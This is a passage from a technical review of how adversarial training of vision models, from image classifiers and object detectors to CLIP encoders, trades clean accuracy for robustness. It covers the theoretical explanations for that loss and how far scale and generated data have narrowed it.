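Accuracy and robustness can also diverge when models aren't trained for robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures and fine-tuned it without adversarial examples. They used five smaller datasets and seven methods, ranging from updating every weight to updating only the final layer. As each model trained, they repeatedly measured its accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures attacked with 15 steps of PGD at 1/255.

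On Caltech-256, a dataset of photographs of 256 kinds of object, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to a peak of about 25% around the 400th update, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy stayed high. Robust accuracy rose and fell this way for all seven methods, peaking within the first three passes through the data.

Robustness fell more steeply on some tasks than on others. It stayed fairly stable on CIFAR-10 during the last two percentage points of improvement in clean accuracy, but dropped sharply during the last ten on Caltech-256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that telling 200 kinds of bird apart forces a network to rely on fine details that an attacker can easily change.

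The choice of weights to update also mattered. For each method, the team drew a curve through the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, then computed the area under the curve. A larger area means a better balance. On CIFAR-10, BitFit, which updates only the constants added inside each layer, scored 0.21, compared with 0.11 for updating all the weights and 0.06 for updating only the final layer. On Caltech-256, the best method was Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules between the existing layers. It scored 0.34, compared with 0.26 for updating all the weights.

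Stopping at the peak would not make a useful defense, because even there an attack with an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget succeeded on three out of four pictures. Accuracy declined only under attack. On a different style of picture, such as clip art instead of photographs, the models' accuracy rose along with their ordinary accuracy and then leveled off.

Adversarial fine-tuning protects models, but how much clean accuracy they lose depends heavily on the method and on which checkpoint the developer keeps. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that take a photograph and look for another picture of the same place, and scored them by how often their first choice was right. After three passes through the data, plain adversarial training had lowered the clean scores by 9.5 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points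 for the paper's method.

If a developer will give up at most ten points of clean accuracy, plain adversarial training scores 21.7% and 28.7% under attack on the two models. The new method scores 47.3% and 55.3% while losing less than five points of clean accuracy. Plain training eventually reaches higher peaks, 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtakes the new method only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points. Comparing only the peaks would therefore favor plain training despite its much larger loss of clean accuracy.

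### Object detectors

An object detector must draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. A common score, mAP@50, combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, averaged over the classes. A box is right if it has the correct label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called SSD on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Standard training gave a score of 78.7 on clean pictures, and adversarial training gave 64.1, a loss of 14.6 points. Under six attacks with an L2 budget of 5.0, the adversarially trained detector scored between 15.1 and 38.4, while the standard one never scored above 1.7. Spread evenly over a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, that budget changes each color value by about 2.5/255.

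The recipe made a large difference. The same adversarial training method in its original form, with batch normalization (layers that rescale the network's internal values), scored only 46.6 on clean pictures and also did worse under all six attacks.

Losses on COCO, a harder dataset with 80 kinds of object, cover a similar range. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) trained a Faster R-CNN detector against L∞ attacks at 4/255, and its clean score fell from 62.2 to 41.2. Starting from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet raised the clean score to 49.3 and the score under an attack on the labels from 18.6 to 25.5. Two other detector designs also gained on both measures, so part of the apparent loss came from a poor starting point.

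Robust training can barely reduce clean accuracy on an easier task. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector trained with this improved recipe found people. It scored 95.9 on a standard set of photographs, against 96.2 for an ordinary detector. On computer-generated scenes it scored higher than the ordinary detector, 92.5 against 86.4. An average over 80 kinds of object would not reveal such exceptions.

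### Image encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns pictures into lists of numbers and one that does the same for captions. They are trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. It can therefore use labels it wasn't trained on. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder, so a loss of accuracy in the encoder can affect all of them.

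Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, compared the original CLIP with robust versions. TeCoA and FARE are two methods that fine-tune CLIP on adversarially altered ImageNet pictures. TeCoA uses the ImageNet labels and FARE does not. ΔCLIP is the team's own model, which trained on adversarial examples from the start of its image training. Besides ImageNet, the tests included ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong:

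| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under L∞ attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 68.9% | 70.8% | not tested |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1% | 47.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 39.6% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 60.0% |

A version of the original CLIP that takes larger pictures had an accuracy of 0% under the attack.

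TeCoA scores 0.6 points lower than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images when trained at 4/255, and 4.6 points higher when trained at 2/255. This comparison favors TeCoA because it was trained on ImageNet labels and the original CLIP was not. The 4/255 version loses 29.3 points on ObjectNet and 51.0 on ImageNet-A. A developer who chose CLIP because it works on unfamiliar pictures would lose much of that advantage.

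Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, trace part of this loss to the switch from captions to a fixed set of labels. They fine-tuned CLIP on altered versions of a million web images, keeping each image's original caption. Across 14 datasets, they report better robustness and a smaller loss of clean accuracy than earlier fine-tuning methods.

Wang and colleagues describe their approach's loss of clean accuracy as "little-to-no", but their comparison cannot establish this. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the original CLIP, takes larger images and was trained on different data, and the team did not test a standard model that matched it in all three respects. ΔCLIP scores 24.7 points below the original CLIP on ImageNet-A, but only 0.4 points below another standard CLIP model, which was trained on a different collection of web images and scores 46.5%. The apparent loss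 from robust training on ImageNet-A is therefore either very large or close to zero, depending on which standard model is the baseline.

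## Why does clean accuracy fall, and must it?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training may force a network to ignore patterns that are useful but easy to alter. It may need more pictures than the usual datasets contain. Current training methods may miss a better solution that exists. The usual definition of robustness may require the wrong behavior. All four explanations have some support, and more than one can be true. Theorists have proved that the loss is unavoidable for some artificial data, but no such proof covers photographs.

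If the network only lacks data or a better training method, the loss of clean accuracy could in principle disappear. But the loss will remain, however much data a developer collects, if fragile patterns contain information found nowhere else in the picture.

### Useful but fragile patterns

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same kind of data to show that defending against one attack can conflict with defending against another. In this data, one strong feature usually matches the label y, which is +1 or −1, and many weak features each lean slightly toward it. For example, the strong feature might be right 95% of the time, alongside 10,000 weak features with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

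The average of the weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features' means but can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

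Standard training makes the classifier rely on the average of the weak features because that average is more accurate than the strong feature. Adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature instead, which lowers clean accuracy by about five points. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a common kind of linear classifier, using slightly more informative weak features. Their classifier had more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy after standard training. After adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy both equaled the accuracy of the strong feature.

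Their main theorem covers every possible classifier. Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right, and η the size of the weak features' mean. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker with an L∞ budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The argument for the 99% case runs as follows:

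1. On 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak features follow the pattern for the right one.
2. The classifier errs on at most 1% of inputs, so it can side with the strong feature on at most a fifth of that 5%.
3. The attacker reverses the weak features. The 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature now look exactly like the inputs in step 1, except that the strong feature is the one to trust.
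4. The classifier still sides with the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, so it gets at most 19% of all inputs right. On the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label.

More data cannot help here, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the data's distribution perfectly.

Real images show some of the same behavior. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits, standard training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was weaker than a certain threshold. Standard training on only the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

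### Learning from fragile patterns alone

Deep networks learn fragile patterns too, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They built a training set that looks completely mislabeled to a person:

1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose a different label for it, such as "deer".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a deer.
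3. Store the picture with the label "deer", although a person still sees a cat.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, the true class determined the new label, so that every cat became a "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes in this second version would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures; the last column uses a subset of ImageNet classes:

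| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, repeated | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label set by true class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tiny alterations must therefore contain patterns that people cannot see but that also occur in real deer and help to identify them.

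Some adversarial examples instead rely on a quirk of one network. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. They identified them by testing whether an example made for one network also affected four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights, and counted it as a bug if it barely did. By one of their measures, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. When they repeated the relabeling experiment with examples designed to leave the other networks unaffected, the new network did no better than guessing.

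Crawford and colleagues tested a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The method gave some protection at very small perturbation budgets, largely by removing bugs, and earlier work had found that it does so without lowering clean accuracy. But it did not make the shared patterns harder to alter. An attacker needed an average L∞ change of 0.013 to manipulate them, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Protection at the usual budgets seems to require changing which patterns the network uses, and one would expect that change to lower clean accuracy.

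The relabeling experiment shows that fragile patterns are useful, but it doesn't prove that clean accuracy must fall, because robust patterns might contain the same information. Ilyas and colleagues describe simple data on which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while robust training finds one that is both robust and perfectly accurate.

### Too little data

A robust classifier may also need far more training examples than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite points.

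For example, suppose each input has 10,000 values. In one class, each value has a mean of either +1 or −1, and in the other class these signs are reversed. Each value varies randomly around its mean with a standard deviation of 5. A learner that sees one labeled example can use that example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier's average score for the correct label is about 10,000, and the noise typically moves the score by about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

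An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise copied from the single training example, so that sum is large. The attacker can lower the score by about 20,300, which makes the classifier fail almost every time. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the weights shrink. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

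The noise in the weights hardly affects clean accuracy because it rarely lines up with the noise in a new input, but an attacker can change the input so that the two line up. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method avoids this problem. In their setting, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of values in an input and ε is the most an attacker can change each value.

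But how much data is needed depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for a robust classifier. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The rounding step made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

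Schmidt and colleagues' experiments fit the explanation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did. This work explains why robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't directly explain why clean accuracy falls.

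In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues assume that changes too small for people to notice don't change the correct label. Under this assumption, people are both accurate and robust, so at least one such classifier exists. They also assume that the network is large enough to represent it, and ask how adversarial training could still lower clean accuracy.

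In a version of their smallest example, each input is three numbers. The true rule adds the first and third, so its weights are (1, 0, 1).

- **Standard training.** The learner sees one input, (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. Many rules fit, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). It is wrong about the first weight by 1 and right about the other two.
- **Training with an altered input.** The learner also sees (1, 1, 0), for which the correct output is again 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

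If the second number varies much more than the first in real data, the new error increases the average squared error more than the old one did. With variances of 1 and 9, the average rises from 1 to 2.5. All the labels were correct and the true rule fits both inputs, but the learner had too few examples to find that rule. With enough varied examples, the error disappears.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a similar case in which the true function is a staircase. Given a few points, standard training fits a straight line that is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to reproduce the flat steps around those points, and the resulting curve is far from the true function elsewhere.

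On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean error less as they added training images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that with very few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it only as they added more. The two results may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks on simple data, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. For attacks strong enough to change the correct label, the loss remains even with infinite data.

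Raghunathan and colleagues then tested whether unlabeled pictures could supply the missing information. A standard network labeled 500,000 extra pictures, and a second network trained on them adversarially. For noiseless linear regression, they proved that a version of this method with unlimited unlabeled data never has a higher clean error than standard training, and that attacks don't increase its error. On CIFAR-10, the method raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network had 95.2% clean accuracy, or 96.4% with the extra pictures, so the loss between networks with equal data fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. That supports the data explanation, but it can't show that more data would eliminate the loss.

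### Are the classes too close together?

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were almost identical, no classifier could protect both from attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close the classes really are. For each training picture, they found the nearest one with a different label under the L∞ norm, and they did the same for each test picture. They set aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures:

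| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |

An attacker could make two pictures identical only if the distance between them were at most twice the attack budget, or 0.062 for CIFAR-10. The smallest distance in that dataset is more than three times as large.

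Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker can move a picture by at most r, some classifier is perfectly accurate on both clean and attacked pictures. It chooses the class nearest to the picture. A clean picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After an attack, it is at most r from the cat class and at least r from the others, so no other class is closer. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

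The proof is sound, but the measurements don't fully support the conclusion. Building the perfect classifier would require every possible picture of a cat or dog, and a dataset contains only some of them. The measured distances don't show that a new cat picture is closer to a known cat picture than to a known dog picture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only collected pictures and so can't guarantee perfect accuracy on all pictures, though they expect rare close pairs to matter little.

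They also answer the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. It applies only if the attacker's budget is at least as large as the distance between the weak features' two means, and they argue that real classes are much further apart than the usual budgets. But the distance between two means is different from the distance between two individual inputs. If 50,000 inputs were drawn from the model with 10,000 weak features, any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, 50 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. These inputs would easily pass the separation test, even though, by the theorem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this data. Separation in a dataset therefore can't rule out an unavoidable loss of accuracy.

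In the same paper, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of clean test pictures, a drop of 16.3 points. The drop was 6.2 points with standard training. So the adversarially trained network was large enough to classify the training pictures, but what it learned carried over poorly to new ones.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this problem. It raised the clean accuracy of TRADES (β = 3) on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and accuracy under PGD from 46.6% to 49.0%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout, and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the loss in clean accuracy can therefore be avoided without new data.

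### Stable scores and wrong answers

Many attempts to improve the training method assume that the network has not learned the hardest adversarial examples well enough, so they give those examples more weight, smaller perturbation budgets or softer labels. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10. They attacked each test picture and measured the average squared difference between its clean and attacked class scores, then compared the attacks that ended in a wrong answer with those that ended in a right one.

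In a standard network tested with random noise, the scores changed more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, as expected. In a network trained and tested with PGD, they changed less on the misclassified images. Adversarial training tries to make scores more stable, and by that measure the network had already learned the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

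Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training pushes too hard for constant scores. The network comes to treat the attacker's changes as noise and loses information that could help to place the decision boundary. The boundary ends up too close to some pictures, which makes it more complicated and lowers clean accuracy. Their alternative asks the scores to change steadily as the picture moves toward its adversarial version. Halfway there, the network's internal response should have changed by half as much:

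‖h(x + αΔ) − h(x)‖ = α · ‖h(x + Δ) − h(x)‖, for every α from 0 to 1

Here h is the network's internal response and Δ is the attacker's change.

The measurement is a reason to be wary of simply training harder on the failures, but it doesn't establish the cause. A picture near the decision boundary gets the wrong label after only a small change in scores, so the scores could move less among the failures because those pictures started closer to the boundary. The failures also include pictures that the network mislabels without any attack, and their scores don't need to move at all.

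### Does the usual definition ask for too much?

Everything so far assumes that the correct label is fixed within the budget. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) question that assumption in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Some pictures are ambiguous, and a small change may make them slightly more or less likely to show a cat. The usual objective still trains the network to give the same probabilities everywhere within the budget.

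Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for picture x, and q(y|x) the network's estimate. The usual robust error is the average over pictures of

max over x′ within the budget of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) )

This compares the network's answer for the altered picture with the truth about the original one. Pang and colleagues compare it with the truth about the altered picture instead:

max over x′ within the budget of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) )

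Suppose the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 90%, and that it falls to 60% for an altered version within the budget. A network that reports these probabilities is as good as any network could be. Its error for this change is 0.23 under the usual definition and zero under the new one. Under the usual definition, then, even the true probabilities don't count as perfectly robust. A network trained to minimize the usual error learns probabilities that are smoother than the true ones, which may reduce its clean accuracy.

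In a demonstration with inputs of a single number and 60,000 training examples, the usual objective led a small network away from the true probabilities. The new objective brought it very close to them. Real datasets give only labels, not true probabilities, so nobody can compute the new error directly. If one replaces the KL divergence with a proper distance, however, the two errors are related:

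|R_usual − C| ≤ R_new ≤ R_usual + C

C is the average, over pictures, of the largest change in the true label probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error makes sense at first because it also lowers the right-hand side, which is the upper limit on the new error. The left-hand side is a lower limit, and it keeps the new error above zero if the usual error falls below C. In another demonstration, C was about 0.12. Once the usual error fell to about C, the new error began to rise while the usual one kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain robust overfitting.

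How much this matters for photographs depends on C, which nobody can measure precisely. If a change of 8/255 almost never affects what a picture shows, as Raghunathan and colleagues assume, C is close to zero and the two definitions nearly agree. The definition would then explain little of the loss in clean accuracy. Researchers choose such small budgets because they expect the picture's content to stay the same. The definition would matter more for blurry or ambiguous pictures and for larger budgets.

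Pang and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence in existing methods with squared error, which improved results under AutoAttack. The improvement shows that the new loss is useful, but it doesn't confirm their explanation, because squared error differs from KL in other ways.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes three definitions of robustness. Under the first, a classifier must label every picture near the original correctly. Under the second, it must label the original correctly and give nearby pictures the same label. Under the third, it only has to give them all the same label, whether or not that label is correct. A classifier that gives every picture the same label satisfies the third definition perfectly, so consistency alone can't be the goal. When labels are uncertain, the first definition is harder to satisfy than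 the second.

### Exact trade-off curves

For simple models, theorists can calculate the whole trade-off, not just prove that one exists. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) does this assuming unlimited training data and computing power, so the loss of clean accuracy can't come from too few examples or a poor training method. The attacker may change some inputs more than others, as long as the root-mean-square L2 change is at most ε.

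In linear regression, a model with weights θ predicts a number, and the clean error SR(θ) is its average squared error. The error under attack is exactly:

AR(θ) = ( √SR(θ) + ε · ‖θ‖₂ )²

Minimizing λ · SR(θ) + AR(θ) for different values of λ traces the best possible trade-offs between the standard risk SR, which is measured on clean images, and the adversarial risk AR, which is measured under attack. A large λ favors clean accuracy, and λ = 0 leaves only the adversarial risk.

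In a simple example, the input x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the output equals x plus random noise of variance 1. An attacker can change x by up to 0.5. The most accurate model on clean data multiplies x by a weight of 1, which gives an error of 1 on clean data and 2.25 under attack. Halving the weight raises the clean error to 1.25 but lowers the error under attack to 1.87, because the attacker's changes now have half the effect. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because the example already assumes unlimited data.

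The trade-off in this example exists only because noise makes the output partly unpredictable. Without the noise, a weight of 1 gives a clean error of zero and an error of 0.25 under attack, while a weight of 0.5 is worse on both, at 0.25 and 0.56. Similarly, Raghunathan and colleagues found no trade-off in noiseless regression once the learner had enough data.

Mehrabi and colleagues studied linear classifiers for two bell-shaped classes and found that the trade-off also depends on the norm that limits the attacker. It vanishes under the L2 norm, because one classifier is best on both measures. They also found a trade-off in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives similar curves, again with unlimited data, for the more familiar attacker, who has the same budget for every input.

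These results rule out the claim that enough data always removes the loss. But they cover linear models and networks with a random first layer, so they don't show how much accuracy a fully trained deep network must lose on photographs.

### Do robust networks categorize as people do?

Researchers who argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists often cite human vision. Tsipras and colleagues also suggested that adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, because it makes them ignore changes that people ignore. If adversarial training only removed the fragile patterns and kept the ones people use, robust networks should classify images much as people do.

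Reznik and colleagues tested this with the pictures described earlier. Pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed about these pictures, and each of the four models matched people's choices no more often than chance. The researchers made the pictures with an image generator and searched for disagreement by adjusting the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, so the pictures contained recognizable forms. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures.

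Ambiguity doesn't explain the low agreement. The four models matched people's choices only 45% to 55% of the time when all ten people chose the same category, and 48% to 53% of the time when people said they were certain. The design didn't make low agreement inevitable either. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the models, that model matched them about 86% to 88% of the time.

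A picture designed to expose a model's mistakes is a harsh test of that model. On pictures designed to make two other models disagree, the four models agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people was not significantly related to a model's size, clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD.

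So even if human vision shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible, current robust networks have not learned to categorize as people do. This weakens the view that adversarial training lowers accuracy only because it replaces machine-specific patterns with human ones. It doesn't show that the loss is avoidable, because a network that categorized more like people might make more mistakes on ImageNet's labels. The evidence is also limited because the pictures lay far outside the small perturbation limits used in training, where adversarial training gives no direct guidance about categories, and because all the networks were trained for the same L∞ threat model.

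## How far have data, scale and new training methods reduced the cost?

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 44.0% when it was later tested with AutoAttack. The best networks since then have reached about 96% and 75%. Most of the improvement came from millions of computer-generated training images, larger networks and longer training. New training methods have added less, and the one with the most striking results turned out to be easy to attack. The gains are smaller outside CIFAR-10.

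### Training on generated pictures

If robust networks lack data, the simplest remedy is to make more of it. A diffusion model can generate new pictures. It learns to remove noise added to real pictures, then makes a new one by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers judge the results by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower score means a closer match.

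The quality of the generated pictures matters as well as their number. Wu, Song and colleagues' *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* lists two earlier results for the same large convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16, trained for equally long. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used 100 million generated pictures and reached 88.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used half as many pictures from a better diffusion model and reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Both accuracies were more than four points higher, although other details of the training may also have differed.

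### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

In 2025, Wu and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. Transformers had done poorly in adversarial training on small datasets because they overfit. The team trained theirs with TRADES at 8/255, on real CIFAR-10 pictures mixed with the 50 million that Zekai Wang and colleagues had generated. The share of generated pictures made a large difference:

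| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images alone worked about as well as the best mix of real and generated images. But the 17-point rise in clean accuracy is larger than most networks would see, because the team didn't use early stopping and the transformer trained only on real images had plenty of time to overfit.

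The next comparison holds the generated pictures constant and varies the network and the length of training. One pass here means 50,000 pictures, the size of the original training set:

| Network | Weights | Passes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
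| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With equal training, the smaller transformer beats a convolutional network three times its size, but only by 1.1 points on clean pictures and 0.6 under attack. Training the larger transformer five times as long adds 1.0 points on clean pictures and 2.8 under attack. The transformers also used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Switching a smaller WideResNet to the same optimizer changed its results by about 0.1 points, so the optimizer doesn't explain the transformers' lead.

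Wu and colleagues also varied the TRADES setting β. In the original experiments, raising it from 1 to 6 had added 7.5 points of robustness. Here, raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.22% to 70.69%. A developer who copies β from an older paper could therefore lose clean accuracy without gaining robustness. But the best value depends on the network. Zekai Wang and colleagues had found that β = 5 gave the highest robust accuracy for WideResNets trained on generated pictures.

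Some of the loss in clean accuracy remains. The larger transformer's clean accuracy of 95.76% is nearly four points below that of the best standard classifier in *VanillaBench*. On CIFAR-100, the same approach raised clean accuracy from the previous record holder's 75.22% to 82.45%, still nearly 14 points below the best standard classifier. Robust accuracy rose only from 42.67% to 44.07%. Wu and colleagues give no results for a standard version of their transformer, so it is unclear how much of these gaps comes from adversarial training.

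### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

To estimate how far more data and computation could go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. They used up to 100 million generated pictures at seven levels of quality, with FID scores from 35.54 down to 1.65. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test pictures, which in simplified notation is:

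L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + FID)ᶜ / Dᵇ + E · (1 + FID)ᵈ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the training set grows, and the third depends on neither. Better pictures can lower the third term, but a loss of E remains even with perfect pictures, where FID is zero. Bartoldson and colleagues converted that remaining loss into an accuracy of about 90% under attack.

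The formula fitted two sets of generated pictures that the team had not used to estimate its constants. It also implied that Zekai Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network for the amount of computation they used. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more pictures. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.11%. With more computation, they reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean pictures.

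Getting near the ceiling by scale alone looks infeasible. The team estimates that it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed. That many operations would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

This forecast extends the fitted curve far beyond the experiments and covers only WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It used 50 million distinct generated pictures instead of 300 million, yet scored 2.1 points higher on clean pictures and 1.3 points higher under AutoAttack. A better design can therefore beat the forecast for a given amount of computation, though nobody has shown that it can raise the ceiling.

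### Can people recognize the pictures that defeat the best model?

The ceiling on robust accuracy may come partly from the test, because the attack makes some pictures hard for people to recognize too. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labeled the altered versions of these pictures, then the originals. On average, they got about 64% of the altered pictures right, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals.

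Assuming the three would also have recognized all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling the formula predicts.

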